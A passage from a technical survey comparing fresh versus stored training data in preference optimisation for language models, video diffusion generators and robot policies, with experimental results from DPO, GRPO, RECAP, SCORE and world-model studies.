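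To test this, they trained Zephyr on answers from Llama-3, which were better than the UltraFeedback answers but less varied. In the first round, Llama-3's answers raised the win rate by 5.4 points and UltraFeedback's by 12.7. After a round on UltraFeedback, Llama-3's answers raised it by a further 8.6 points, UltraFeedback's by 3.0, and Zephyr's own by 12.5. Llama-3's answers were off-policy for Zephyr in both rounds, so whether data are on-policy can't be the whole explanation.

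Coverage helps explain this. If a weak model almost never writes a good answer, comparing two of its answers reveals little about what a good one looks like. Zhao and colleagues similarly distinguish off-policy data, which can introduce behaviour the model wouldn't reliably produce, from on-policy data, which correct the model in situations it actually reaches, so a developer may need both.

Sun and colleagues also propose an inexpensive test for choosing between stored and fresh answers. For each prompt, a judge compares two of the model's own answers with two stored ones. If the judge prefers the stored answers more often, the developer trains on those, and otherwise samples fresh ones. The test identified the better option for all three starting models. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on fresh answers, when the judge preferred Zephyr's own answers in 58% of comparisons but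 stored data still gave the larger gain. A video developer could try the test on a few hundred prompts before paying for tens of thousands of videos, but would need a judge that works well on video.

### A few large batches

When every round involves a long wait, developers must often choose between two or three large batches and none at all. The guarantee from Kim, Yun and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how much they lose by using fewer rounds. Dividing the error by k in one round takes a batch on the order of k² × C pairs. The table applies this to a tenfold reduction in error, with batches of equal size.

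| Rounds | Pairs per batch | Total pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 C | 100 C |
| 2 | 10 C | 20 C |
| 3 | 4.6 C | 14 C |
| 5 | 2.5 C | 13 C |
| 10 | 1.6 C | 16 C |

By this estimate, a second round cuts the number of samples by 80%, and rounds after the third save very little. The figures leave out constants and apply only when C is at least about 100. They also rest on the assumption that coverage is equally poor in every round, which is why ten rounds look worse than five. If coverage improves quickly enough as the model approaches the desired policy, the middle batches can be much smaller. Kim, Yun and colleagues suggest sampling most heavily at the beginning, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when the aim is precision.

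They also designed a sampler that removes C from the requirement and converges in two rounds. Half of each batch comes from the current model and half from a fixed distribution, chosen before training to make its outputs as informative as possible about every feature. The first round produces a model with good coverage, and the second uses that model's outputs to reach the desired precision.

This method needs on the order of d × R²/ε² pairs, where d is the number of features, so it needs fewer than ordinary offline training when C is larger than d × R². The developer could produce three quarters of the samples before training starts, because they don't depend on any update. That would suit a laboratory or a slow simulator. But the developer has to know which features matter and be able to produce outputs with chosen features, which is hard for video. Kim, Yun and colleagues proved that the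 sampler works under their assumptions but didn't include it in their experiments.

On general chat, three rounds of ordinary on-policy DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 32.0% to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%. Three passes of off-policy DPO reached 41.3%, so on-policy training overtook it only in the second round. The off-policy model did slightly better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions (57.2% against 55.5%), so a higher win rate doesn't establish that a model's answers are more truthful.

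A separate experiment on summarisation compared five on-policy rounds with five passes over the first round's data. The on-policy model kept improving, while the model trained on repeated data stopped improving early and then got worse. But the on-policy runs used five times as many rollouts, so the comparison favours fresh data less when each rollout is expensive.

Research on iterative DPO commonly uses three rounds, as does the iterative baseline in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026). *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes an even cheaper option, which is to generate a single batch from the model before DPO starts or resumes and mix it with existing off-policy data. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that the order of the on-policy and off-policy data may also matter.

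None of these experiments directly compares two or three large batches with continuous sampling at the same total number of rollouts. Lanchantin and colleagues come closest, but their chat run lasted up to 1,500 updates, so refreshing every 10 updates meant about 150 rounds. When they refreshed every 100 updates, training on chat was unstable. The model would have gone through all 1,000 prompts about three times between refreshes, and they had not adjusted the training settings for the longer interval. A larger set of prompts or smaller updates might have helped.

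For a strong starting model, the evidence favours refreshing the training outputs at least once, and several large batches may capture most of the benefit of continuous sampling. A weak model may need good stored examples first. The number of batches also limits which mistakes training can correct. If a model starts leaving out termination dates after the second of three batches, feedback on the third can still catch the problem. But a mistake that first appears after the third batch gets no training feedback, so the developer needs to sample some new outputs from the finished model to find it.

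## Video generation

Developers of video models can save time and compute by training on stored clips, regenerating only part of a clip, or reusing clips they have already scored. They can also generate complete clips faster.

### How a diffusion model makes a video

A diffusion model works on a compressed version of the video. Most recent generators use a form called flow matching. In training, the developer mixes a real video x₁ with random noise x₀,

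xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁,

and the model learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the video. To generate a clip, the system starts from pure noise at t = 0 and takes a series of steps, each in the direction the model predicts at that point. The early steps fix the layout and overall motion, and the late ones fill in textures and lettering. Typical schedules have 30 to 50 steps, according to Zhu and colleagues, the team behind BlockAlign. Many systems run the model twice per step, with and without the prompt, and exaggerate the difference so that the clip follows the prompt more closely. This technique, classifier-free guidance, brings the total to between 60 and 100 passes per clip.

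GRPO multiplies those passes by the number of clips per prompt and adds training passes. It makes the steps that led to an above-average clip more probable. In the ordinary sampler, the starting noise determines every later step, so there are no probabilities to change. Developers therefore add a little new noise during sampling, so that each step is drawn from a bell curve around the model's prediction, and training moves the centre of that curve.

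Generating a group of eight clips with 20 steps each takes 160 passes through the network, ignoring guidance. In the basic method, the update then goes back over every step of every clip. Each training pass takes about three times as much compute as a generation pass because it also works backwards through the network, so the update adds the equivalent of 480 more generation passes. *Flash-GRPO* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual requirement for a 14-billion-parameter video model at hundreds of GPU-days per experiment.

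### Training on stored pairs

DPO needs the probability of each stored clip, which nobody can compute exactly for a diffusion model, so researchers use the denoising error instead. They mix a stored clip with noise, have the model predict the direction, and measure the squared difference from the true one. A lower error stands in for a higher probability. If e is the trained model's error and e₀ the reference model's, the loss on a pair is

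−log σ( −β( [e(y⁺) − e₀(y⁺)] − [e(y⁻) − e₀(y⁻)] ) ).

An update needs only one or a few noise levels per clip, so it takes a handful of passes, while generating the two clips would take dozens.

This loss has the same weakness as DPO for text, because it can fall while the model gets worse at both clips. With β = 50, if the error rises by 0.01 on the preferred clip and by 0.03 on the rejected one, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.31.

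The choice of noise levels in training also matters a great deal. Training usually draws them from the whole range, although a sampler with 40 steps visits only 40 of them. *Diffusion-APO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with BlockAlign, concentrated training around the levels that the sampler visits and combined five levels in each update. The team trained a fine-tuned copy of Wan2.1, an open video generator, on the same 19,000 human-labelled samples with ordinary DPO and with the new method, using about the same compute for each. Human raters checked clips for 400 test prompts and found distortion in 21% of clips before this training, 15% after ordinary DPO and 8% after the new method. More than half of the improvement therefore came from changing the training method while keeping the data fixed. Researchers who change both the loss and the source of the clips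 can easily attribute an improvement to the wrong one.

DPO also trains the model on different states from those it meets during generation, a problem similar to the one DAgger addressed for the kart. When generating, the model continues from its own earlier steps, including their mistakes, but in DPO it continues from a finished clip with noise added, which may be cleaner than anything it reaches by itself. Online DPO has the same problem, because adding noise to a new clip doesn't recreate the steps that produced it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their own training states only approximate the ones their model passes through.

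Some stored pairs need neither a generator nor a rater. *TeleBoost* describes pairs in which the preferred clip is high-quality real footage or a successful generation, and the rejected clip is a damaged copy. The damage can be reversing the frames so that water flows upwards, shuffling nearby frames, or repeating frames until the motion stalls. Because the two clips look alike in every other way, the model can't learn to tell them apart by camera grain or lighting. But these pairs only teach it to avoid defects that the developers thought of, so reversed footage doesn't help correct a model that generates people with a third foot.

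The same team computes most of its preference updates at low resolution or on short clips, for example 480p and two seconds, to save memory. Structural failures are easy to see in these clips, but a two-second clip can't show that a face starts to change after eight seconds.

### Partly fresh pairs

In the BlockAlign experiments, Zhu and colleagues made each new clip by mixing a curated reference clip with noise, until the mixture was about 92% noise, and having the current model finish it. This skips the first four of the fast model's 10 steps. Those steps set the layout, so the new clip keeps the layout of the reference but has the textures of the current model.

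They used the continuation in two kinds of training pair. To teach texture, they preferred the reference clip to the continuation, which has the same layout but the model's weaker detail. To teach composition, they preferred the continuation to a clip that the model made entirely from noise, since both have the model's textures but only the continuation has the reference's layout. A texture pair takes six generation steps and a composition pair takes 16. The team's online run generates four full clips per prompt, which takes 40 steps, and it also needs a judge.

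The method saves on judges by assuming that the reference clip is always better than the model's output. When the reference is mediocre, or the model happens to improve on it, the label is wrong and nobody checks it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this but expect the pairs to help on average.

They used these pairs on RefVid-V4, an in-house generator with 30 billion parameters. Half of the training samples were human-labelled pairs from a stored set of 5,000, and the other half was split equally between the two kinds of continuation. On MiniMax-H3 they used only new clips. The table gives the results of blind comparisons on 150 test prompts for product advertising. Five raters judged each comparison, and the results not shown in the table were ties.

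| Model | Training clips | Updates | Trained version preferred | Original preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefVid-V4 | Stored pairs and partial continuations | 1,500 | 54.0% | 33.3% |
| MiniMax-H3 | Four new clips per prompt | 1,500 | 51.3% | 34.7% |
| MiniMax-H3, different 10-step copy | Four new clips per prompt | 500 | 56.0% | 25.3% |

The first two rows can't be used to compare offline with online training, because the starting models, losses, label sources and defects to fix all differed. Zhu and colleagues say that they did not design the experiments to compare strategies. The last row shows how much the starting point can matter, since the same online method won by a wider margin, with a third of the updates, on another fast copy of the same model. The RefVid-V4 result doesn't show how much the continuations contributed, because no run used the human-labelled pairs alone.

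These improvements barely changed the scores from automatic judges. On a five-point scale, GPT-6 Astra's rating rose from 3.67 to 3.71 for RefVid-V4 and from 3.65 to 3.70 for MiniMax-H3. Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that a hand that deforms briefly ruins a clip for a person but hardly changes a score based on sampled frames. The studies below that report only automated scores may therefore understate similar improvements.

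Diffusion-APO halves the number of new clips in a simpler way. The developer takes a stored clip that people have marked as good or bad, and the current model makes one new clip for the same input. The new clip counts as rejected if the stored one was marked good, and as preferred if the stored one was marked bad. This method doesn't use a judge either. As the model improves, more of its new clips will be better than the stored "good" ones, but the method will still count them as rejected.

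Zhu and colleagues used this "half-online" method as the middle stage of a longer sequence, starting from a fine-tuned copy of the newer Wan2.2.

| Stage, in order | Clips in each pair | Source of the preference | Distorted clips, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, 300 updates | Two new | A vision-language model tuned on human choices | 14.0%, 7.5% |
| Half-online, 300 updates | One stored, one new | Existing label on the stored clip | 7.5%, 7.5% |
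| Offline, 300 updates | Two stored | People, who labelled 50,000 pairs | 7.5%, 5.0% |
| Distillation to remove the extra guidance passes | None | None | 5.0%, 7.0% |
| Offline again, 200 updates | Two stored | Existing labels | 7.0%, 4.5% |

The half-online stage was meant to improve instruction following rather than reduce distortion. Raters compared its outputs with the previous stage's on 256 prompts. They preferred the half-online stage on 86 prompts and the previous stage on 22, and the other 148 were ties.

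The online stage removed the most distortion, but it also came first, when there was most to remove. If all stages used the same 400 test prompts, the offline stage reduced the number of distorted clips from about 30 to 20, which is a fairly small difference to draw conclusions from. An automatic judge ranked the new clips in the online stage, while people ranked the stored clips in the offline stage. The offline stage may therefore have helped because people see defects that the automatic judge misses, which is how Zhu and colleagues interpret it. The whole sequence took about 64,000 H200 GPU-hours, more than three times as many as the MiniMax-H3 run.

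### Reusing clips that already have scores

A clean test of the data source would change only which clips the model trains on, keeping the starting model, loss, judge and GPU-hours the same. Tang and colleagues did most of this for text. For video, *OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test than either Alibaba study.

Ordinary GRPO discards every clip after the update. Zhang and colleagues store the best clip from each group, keeping at most one per prompt, and gradually lower the scores of older clips so that newer ones replace them. In later rounds, most groups contain only new clips, but some include one stored clip in place of a new one.

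Because an older version of the model made the stored clip, its effect on the update needs a correction. Zhang and colleagues multiply it by

(probability of the clip's denoising path under the current model) / (probability under the model that made it),

which reduces the influence of clips that the current model would hardly ever make. They apply this weight separately from GRPO's clipping rule. When they merged the two, the rule discarded more than 40% of the stored samples, because it was measuring the change since an old model instead of the change in the current update. Kept separate, it discarded 11.8%.

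The last few denoising steps add so little noise that the bell curve becomes very narrow, and a tiny disagreement between two versions of the model then changes the probability enormously. Zhang and colleagues therefore use only the early part of a stored path and have the current model redo the end. Training was unstable without this change, and it diverged without the correction weight.

The method reached ordinary GRPO's final score in 30.1% of the training time on a task in which a small version of Wan2.1 had to show specified words in a video. Across this task and three image tasks, it needed on average 34.2% as many updates as GRPO. Automatic judges produced the scores, using a text-recognition program for the lettering tasks, and there were no human raters.

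Replacing one clip in some of the groups hardly reduces the number of clips the developer has to generate per update. The saving comes from needing fewer updates. When a task is hard, a good clip is rare, and ordinary GRPO uses it only once. The store lets the model learn from it repeatedly. Because the store held only good clips, the experiment varied the quality of the data as well as its age. Training converged 23.1% faster with 5% stored samples. It converged faster still with 25%, but became less stable and sometimes diverged. The result supports mixing a few good old clips into fresh data, but provides little evidence about replacing fresh data altogether.

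*Efficient Off-Policy RL for Video Generation via Forward-Consistent Reward Matching* goes further by removing the need for a record of how each clip was made. Like DPO, its method (FCRM) starts from the optimal solution of the RLHF objective. It computes a score from the denoising loss on a finished clip and trains the model until that score matches the reward. It can use any clip that has a reward, whether the clip came from the current model, an older model or a camera.

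Squaring the matching error introduces a bias because the denoising loss is a noisy estimate. If the true error is a and the noise has variance s², the squared estimate averages a² + s², so training would partly optimize for lower noise. FCRM instead multiplies two independent estimates, and their product averages exactly a².

FCRM's developers tested it with new clips, with replayed clips, offline and on few-step generators, and report better results than earlier methods on standard benchmarks. They also argue that training a video model only on its own output, which is often flawed, can amplify artefacts and encourage reward hacking. That is a reason to use other data even when generating clips takes little time and compute. But matching rewards on stored clips doesn't solve the coverage problem, because a defect that appears in none of them has no reward to match.

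### Cheaper complete clips

Flash-GRPO still generates every clip in full with the current model, but it adds noise, and later computes the gradient, at only one denoising step. In the example of eight clips with 20 steps, this reduces the update from the equivalent of 480 passes to 24, and the total from 640 to 184. Generation now accounts for 87% of the work, so reducing the update further would save little.

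A simple version of this idea adds noise at a different step for each clip in a group. Some clips then score lower only because noise at their step does more damage, and GRPO treats this as a difference in quality. He and colleagues therefore use the same step for every clip in a group and vary it between prompts. They also rescale the gradient, because the mathematics of adding noise gives some steps far more weight than others for no good reason. On Wan2.1 with 1.3 billion parameters, the simple version left the score from HPSv3, a learned judge of visual quality, at 4.64, about where it started (4.67). Sharing the step raised the score to 5.31, and rescaling raised it to 5.42.

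HPSv3 was also the training reward, so those numbers are weak evidence that the videos improved. The scores below come from VBench, a separate set of automated measures, and were taken after 350 GPU-hours of training with each method.

| | Aesthetic quality | Image quality | Subject consistency | Correct objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.46 | 66.79 | 97.56 | 88.84 |
| GRPO with gradients at half the steps | 65.79 | 68.60 | 97.28 | 87.92 |
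| Earlier one-step method | 65.92 | 65.96 | 98.46 | 88.15 |
| Flash-GRPO | 66.43 | 68.28 | 98.70 | 90.00 |

Flash-GRPO scores higher on three of the four, by a point or two. The comparison may overstate its advantage, because the ordinary GRPO run was unstable and its reward collapsed between 200 and 400 GPU-hours, and He and colleagues compared the methods within that range. Better settings might have prevented the collapse. They also report a sixfold reduction in training compute. By the rough count above, taking one gradient step instead of ten reduces the compute per update by a factor of only about 2.2, so the rest presumably comes from steadier learning. They again found stable progress on the 14-billion-parameter model, but had no human ratings at either size.

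BlockAlign speeds up generation itself by training the fast copy of the model that users will get. The fast copy makes several small predictions at the start of each step and averages them into one long move. An ordinary preference loss trains the small predictions separately, and at intermediate points where the fast copy never stops. BlockAlign instead trains the averaged prediction, and adds noise only up to the levels at which a step begins.

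The choice of loss determined whether training worked. With identical data and settings, the ordinary loss made RefVid-V4 worse, and raters preferred the original model on 70.0% of prompts and the trained one on 20.7%. They preferred BlockAlign to the ordinary loss by 82.7% to 12.0%, and by 64.0% to 17.3% on MiniMax-H3.

Training the deployed model also avoids the loss of quality that comes from aligning a model first and making it faster afterwards. In the Diffusion-APO sequence, distortion rose from 5.0% to 7.0% when the team sped up the aligned model, and they had to train it again.

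The improvement looks smaller outside advertising clips. OmniVBench, a public benchmark with 813 prompts, combines scores for fidelity to reference material, instruction following and video quality. Zhu and colleagues found better video quality in all seven of its task families, but the overall score fell from 70.46 to 70.33 with the benchmark's usual judge and rose from 77.24 to 77.51 with GPT-4o. For five-second clips, the trained fast model scored 70.14, while MiniMax-H3's leaderboard entry scored 72.41. If that entry used the full number of steps, preference training did not make up for the drop in score caused by the speedup.

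On another benchmark, OpenS2V-Eval, the trained model's clips were smoother and scored higher for aesthetics, but contained about 11% less movement by one measure. Zhu and colleagues regard the amount of movement as neither good nor bad. But a judge that rejects any clip with a deformed limb can favor clips in which limbs stay still, and it would be useful to know whether that reduced movement here.

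### What production pipelines do

Production teams mostly combine these methods. *TeleBoost*, for example, has three stages. First, supervised fine-tuning makes the model's behaviour more stable, with extra weight on clips whose geometry falls apart when the camera moves and extra supervision on how fluids flow. The second stage is GRPO with automatic judges. The third is DPO on a mixture of expert-labelled pairs, damaged footage, and new pairs from the GRPO-trained model, ranked by automatic critics and filters. The team calls this last stage offline, but it includes recent model output, collected once.

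Clips take a lot of compute to generate, so the GRPO stage includes a way to learn more from each one. With a single score for the whole clip, if a hand collapses at the third second, the update may penalise the background and lighting too. The team uses a pretrained vision model to map which regions and moments matter most, and distributes the clip's advantage according to that map.

Training on fresh clips can still make a model worse if the judge is poor. In one of *TeleBoost*'s tests, a model trained with plain GRPO scored below the starting model on seven of eight automated measures. On the image-to-video task, one measure of how well the clip matches the text fell from 1.06 to 0.23. The baseline was the team's own version and may not have been well tuned. Their remedy compares the scores in each group with scores from earlier in training and gives less weight to prompts on which the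 judge seems unreliable. With this remedy, the trained model scored above the starting model on five of the eight measures.

Raters compared the finished *TeleBoost* model with Wan2.2, the public model it started from. They preferred *TeleBoost* in about 55% of comparisons and Wan2.2 in 22%, as calculated from the published win rate and margin. The advantage was large for motion and following the prompt, and small for visual quality. The comparison covers the whole pipeline, so it doesn't show how much any one stage contributed.

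ByteDance reports that it similarly trained its video generator Seedance 1.0 (2025) with supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF with separate reward models for different aspects of a video, and that it kept this order for Seedance 1.5 pro later that year.

*TeleBoost* ends with a DPO stage on stored pairs because automatic scores can't express some of what people want, such as pacing and emotional tone. It also describes extensive trial and error as impractical for video because of the cost of rollouts, but doesn't give this as the reason for the DPO stage. The Diffusion-APO team likewise presents its offline stage as a way to use careful human labels. Human judgement was the scarce resource in both cases, and both teams saved it for last. Sun and colleagues found that the opposite order worked best for Zephyr in their text experiments, with stored data first and fresh data second. The BlockAlign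 team also suggests starting with stored or partly fresh data and finishing online, so there is no settled practice.

These results all concern quality, and none of them measures whether training made harmful clips more or less likely. That depends partly on filters outside the model and needs separate tests.

### Whether faster generation favours fresh clips

Video generation is rapidly getting faster. *Reward Forcing* (2025) describes a few-step model that streams video at 23.1 frames a second, close to normal playback speed. *MeanFlowNFT* reports a VBench score of 84.33 for a version of Wan 2.1 that needs only four steps, compared with 82.57 for LongCat-Video RL, which uses 50. Automated scores like these should carry limited weight, and *Diffusion-APO* found that VBench no longer separates strong models well. Still, few-step models now seem good enough to be worth training directly.

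With faster generation, a fresh training step in the MiniMax-H3 run now takes about 8 times as much compute as a step on stored pairs. That is just below the rough break-even ratio for stored pairs that loosely match the desired policy. If generation took no time, the ratio would fall to about 4, because the judge would still use compute. On compute alone, the case for stored clips is therefore getting weaker.

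Developers may use a faster generator to make longer and sharper clips instead of reducing the compute each clip takes. Because of attention, compute grows faster than clip length, so the developer of a model that makes one-minute films may need as much compute per video as makers of 15-second clips did before the speedup.

Faster chips don't make human judgement cheaper either. Suppose people had replaced the automatic judge in the MiniMax-H3 run. Each update required judging 12 groups of four clips, and watching four 15-second clips takes a minute, so 12 raters at a time could probably have kept up. Covering all 200 hours in shifts would have taken 2,400 hours of work. At $30 an hour, that would have cost $72,000, nearly as much as renting the GPUs. With five raters per group, as in the team's final evaluation, it would have cost $360,000. If generation became five times faster again, the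 raters would be the slowest part of the loop. A developer who wanted human judgement would then probably still collect it in batches, on clips from an earlier version of the model.

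## Robotics

Faster generation makes new videos easier to obtain, but a robot still has to carry out every trial in real time, and a person has to reset the scene afterwards. That person also has to watch, because a robot can drop things, jam its gripper or hit the table while its policy is being trained. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) give this labour as the reason developers have few real trials to train on.

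A larger fleet collects trials faster but also breaks down more often. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots trained on one task at the same time, and one of them had a fault every 22 minutes on average, or about once per 35 hours of robot time. Faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time, because the other robots kept working while the system restarted the affected one. But people still had to reset every scene and record whether each attempt had succeeded.

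### Why most robot policies start from demonstrations

Most recent robot policies of this kind are vision-language-action models. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers take a model that already handles images and text, add a part that outputs movements, and train it on recordings of robots at work. The model receives camera images and an instruction such as "open the book cover", and returns a short sequence of actions.

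Most of the recordings are human demonstrations, because a policy that moved at random would almost never make an espresso, so reinforcement learning would have no successes to reinforce. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on the target robot is still the default. But a policy that only imitates can hardly do better than the people it copies, and its small mistakes compound, as they did for the kart.

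Many robot policies produce actions by flow matching, as video generators do, so the exact probabilities that PPO and GRPO need are hard to compute. Researchers therefore often decide which recorded actions were good and train the policy to imitate those.

### A few rounds of real trials

The shirt-folding robot learned through RECAP, a method the company Physical Intelligence used to train its model π*0.6. After each round of trials, the developers retrain the value function on all the data collected so far for the task, relabel the actions as positive or negative, and retrain the policy. In some trials, an operator takes over when the robot is making a serious mistake, and these corrections always count as positive.

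The label for any other action depends on how the value function's prediction changes over the next 50 steps. Leaving aside a rescaling, the score is

(predicted steps remaining now) − (predicted steps remaining 50 steps later) − 50.

If the predicted number of remaining steps falls from 400 to 330 over 50 steps, the robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress, and the score is 20. If it falls only to 380, the score is −30. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the actions in new trials counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the robot already succeeded most of the time but was slow, they counted only the top 10% as positive.

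Each round starts from the pretrained model because repeatedly retraining the latest version could make it drift. Most of the training data are therefore off-policy, coming from people and earlier versions of the policy.

The table shows how much real experience each task took, beyond the demonstrations. Amin and colleagues report the number of trials, not hours, so the hours here are estimates based on every trial running to the time limit used in testing. They exclude resets.

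| Task | Real trials | Robot time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 2 rounds of 300, no corrections | 33 hours | Over 90% success after the first round; 50% more items folded per hour after the second |
| Varied laundry | 450 alone, 287 with corrections | 102 hours | More than twice as many successes per hour; about half as many failures |
| Espresso | 414 alone, 429 with corrections | 47 hours | More than twice as many successes per hour; about half as many failures |
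| Cardboard boxes | 2 rounds of 600 alone and 360 with corrections | 320 hours | Twice as many successes per hour after the second round |

These gains are measured against the same model after demonstrations alone, so they come from the added experience. But Amin and colleagues didn't test whether spending the same hours on extra demonstrations would have helped as much. Stopping after one round can also be risky. In the box task, boxes per hour fell after the first round and doubled only after the second.

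It is less clear how much the robots learned without human corrections. Amin and colleagues describe the orange T-shirt experiment, which reached 97% success, as reinforcement learning with no corrections, but their appendix lists about 1,000 unaided attempts and 658 with corrections. The T-shirts and shorts result is better evidence of learning without corrections, since it used none in either account. By then the robot was nearly as fast as the person who gave the demonstrations and had become difficult to correct. Amin and colleagues also say that operators intervene inconsistently and can't teach subtle improvements such as speed.

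The team also tried a version of PPO on the data from the T-shirts and shorts task, but it hardly improved on the demonstration-trained model. PPO was unstable unless each update was very small. Amin and colleagues suggest that this instability was partly because collecting new robot data every few updates was too expensive. They also say they chose to train in batches for convenience, so expense may not have been the only reason.

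Other developers have adopted parts of the method. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) describes a robot model that learns first from operators' corrections and then with RECAP. Its value function learns from both successful and failed attempts, but its policy trains only on the successful ones. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Physical Intelligence's later model π0.7 takes a description of each recording's quality as an input, which lets it benefit from poor recordings.

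The 96-robot project used corrections only at the beginning. After that, the robots worked alone and shared their experience. When an attempt failed, the system took up to three seconds of video and joint positions from just before the end and searched the successful attempts for similar moments. It then trained more often on what the successful robots had done at those moments. Success at packaging a phone rose from 79.2% to 98.3% of 120 trials on two robots that had not helped collect the data. On five tasks, the final policies succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of trials.

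This method never trains on the actions in failed attempts, so a failure helps only if some robot has handled a similar situation well. If every robot that lets a phone slip then drops it, the system has no successful recovery to copy, and a person would have to demonstrate one.

Software can also do some of the judging. In *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026) made preference pairs from stored robot attempts by measuring how far each segment advanced along an expert's demonstration. On a set of benchmark manipulation tasks, their method did better than supervised fine-tuning, and it used no human labels.

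### Training in a hand-built simulator

In a conventional simulator, engineers model the robot, the objects and the physics. Resets are instant, collisions break nothing, and thousands of copies can run at once. A physical robot that performs 10 actions per second would need 46 days of continuous movement to perform 40 million actions. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (Yu, Huey et al., 2026) used more than 40 million actions for training in simulation, and one of its experiments checked progress only once every 40 million steps.

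The main difficulty is that reinforcement learning can exploit small errors in the simulator. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that has to reach a light bulb. In reality a barrier blocks the direct route, but the simulator omits it, so a policy trained there without restrictions goes straight for the bulb and hits the real barrier.

Their method, SCORE, uses demonstrations to decide which actions the simulator may change. They first train a flow-matching policy on real demonstrations, then freeze it and load it into a simulated copy of the scene. The frozen policy computes an action from an observation o and random noise z. Normally z is drawn at random, but SCORE trains a small second network to choose it:

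action = frozen policy(o, z) + small adjustment.

Apart from the small adjustment, the second network can only choose actions that the frozen policy can already produce. Yu and colleagues call this a support constraint, because a policy's support is the set of actions it gives a probability above zero.

The usual alternative is a penalty for moving away from the original policy, like the one in RLHF. Suppose the demonstrations take a slow route 90% of the time and a fast one 10% of the time, and never go through the barrier. A strong penalty keeps the robot on the slow route most of the time, while a weak one may let it try to go through the barrier. The support constraint lets it take the fast route every time and still keeps it from trying the barrier.

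Yu and colleagues tested this on eight tasks with a robot hand, including pouring a ball from one cup into another and picking up a credit card. They collected 890 real demonstrations in total and ran no further real trials for training.

| Method | Restriction on the policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Not trained in simulation | 1.8% | 37.8% |
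| Unrestricted reinforcement learning | None | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| RialTo, an earlier method | Penalty for departing from demonstrations | 62.4% | 26.9% |
| Residual learning | Small adjustments to each action | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Choosing the noise only | Actions the frozen policy can produce | 76.1% | 79.2% |
| SCORE | The same, plus small adjustments | 76.2% | 89.9% |

Unrestricted training raised the simulated score by 60 points but lowered the real one by 20. To push a ball into a goal, the robot learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball, which worked in 91.1% of simulated attempts and 20.0% of real ones. With the light bulb, it twisted so hard that it pulled the stand off the table. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the drop in the real score, since Yu and colleagues tried 150 configurations.

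SCORE probably did better in the real tests than in simulation because the simulated tests were harder. They varied the physics and the starting positions widely, whereas the real tests, which covered five tasks, used a narrower range of starting positions. Each task also had only 8 to 24 real trials per method, so the result for any single task is uncertain. The average difference between SCORE and unrestricted training is much too large to be explained by the small number of trials.

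SCORE can improve only on behaviour that the demonstrations cover. Yu and colleagues trained two policies to pinch a cube, starting from the same 70 good demonstrations. One policy also saw 40 more good grasps, and the other saw 40 demonstrations in which the operator deliberately missed or dropped the cube and then recovered. The two did equally well before training in simulation. Afterwards, the policy that had seen recoveries succeeded in all real trials, and the other in 40%. Similarly, a policy trained to grasp bottles could learn in simulation to pick up a carrot, with 67% success on the real robot, because it sometimes pinched a bottle by the neck. A policy trained on cups could not.

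### Training inside a learned world model

Simulators for cloth, liquids and marker ink are hard to write by hand. A world model instead learns from recordings to predict how these materials behave. In robotics, it is usually a video generator that takes the current image and the robot's next actions and produces the images that should follow. The policy uses those images to choose more actions, and the two alternate until the simulated attempt ends.

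GRPO needs multiple attempts that start from the same state, which is hard to arrange on a real robot. With imagined attempts, a developer can start as many as needed from the same image.

Guo and colleagues used a world model called Ctrl-World to train a policy on five kinds of task: stacking blocks, opening a book, wiping a whiteboard, scooping snacks and drawing a circle. They gave the policy 25 demonstrations of each task and then ran two rounds of the following steps:

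1. The real robot makes 50 attempts at each task, and a person records which ones succeed.
2. The world model trains on all of these attempts, including the failures.
3. The policy makes 500 imagined attempts at each task inside the world model.
4. A vision-language model picks out the imagined successes, and the policy trains on these together with the real successes.

The second step corrects the world model's over-optimistic predictions. Most demonstrations succeed, so when a gripper closes near an object, the object nearly always comes up with it. A world model trained on these recordings can learn to predict that every grasp will work, even one that misses by a centimetre.

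To measure this, Guo and colleagues took 50 real clips in which the robot touched an object. They replayed the recorded actions in two versions of the world model and compared the predicted outcomes with the real ones.

| Recordings used to adapt the world model | Real successes predicted to succeed | Real failures predicted to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 28 of 30 | 11 of 20 |
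| Demonstrations and the policy's own attempts | 26 of 30 | 1 of 20 |

If these rates held for whole attempts by a policy that succeeds 46% of the time, as this one did at the start, about 41% of the first world model's imagined successes would be failures in reality. The policy would learn from those failures as if they had worked. With the second world model, about 6% of the imagined successes would be failures.

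The judge can also mistake failures for successes. When Guo and colleagues asked it directly whether an attempt had succeeded, it approved 8 of 18 failures. They then accepted an attempt only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 80%, which greatly reduced these errors.

The fairest comparison is with a policy trained on the successes from the same number of real attempts, but on no imagined ones. Both policies started at 46.0%.

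| Training data | After one round (250 real attempts) | After two rounds (500 real attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes only | 64.8% | 75.2% |
| Real and imagined successes | 74.4% | 86.8% |

Real attempts account for 29 of the 41 points gained, and imagined ones for the other 12. One round with imagined attempts did about as well as two rounds without them, so the world model replaced roughly 250 real attempts. With 250 test trials per policy, the final 12-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Differences on individual tasks could be, such as 86% against 82% for opening a book.

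### When imagined grasps fail in reality

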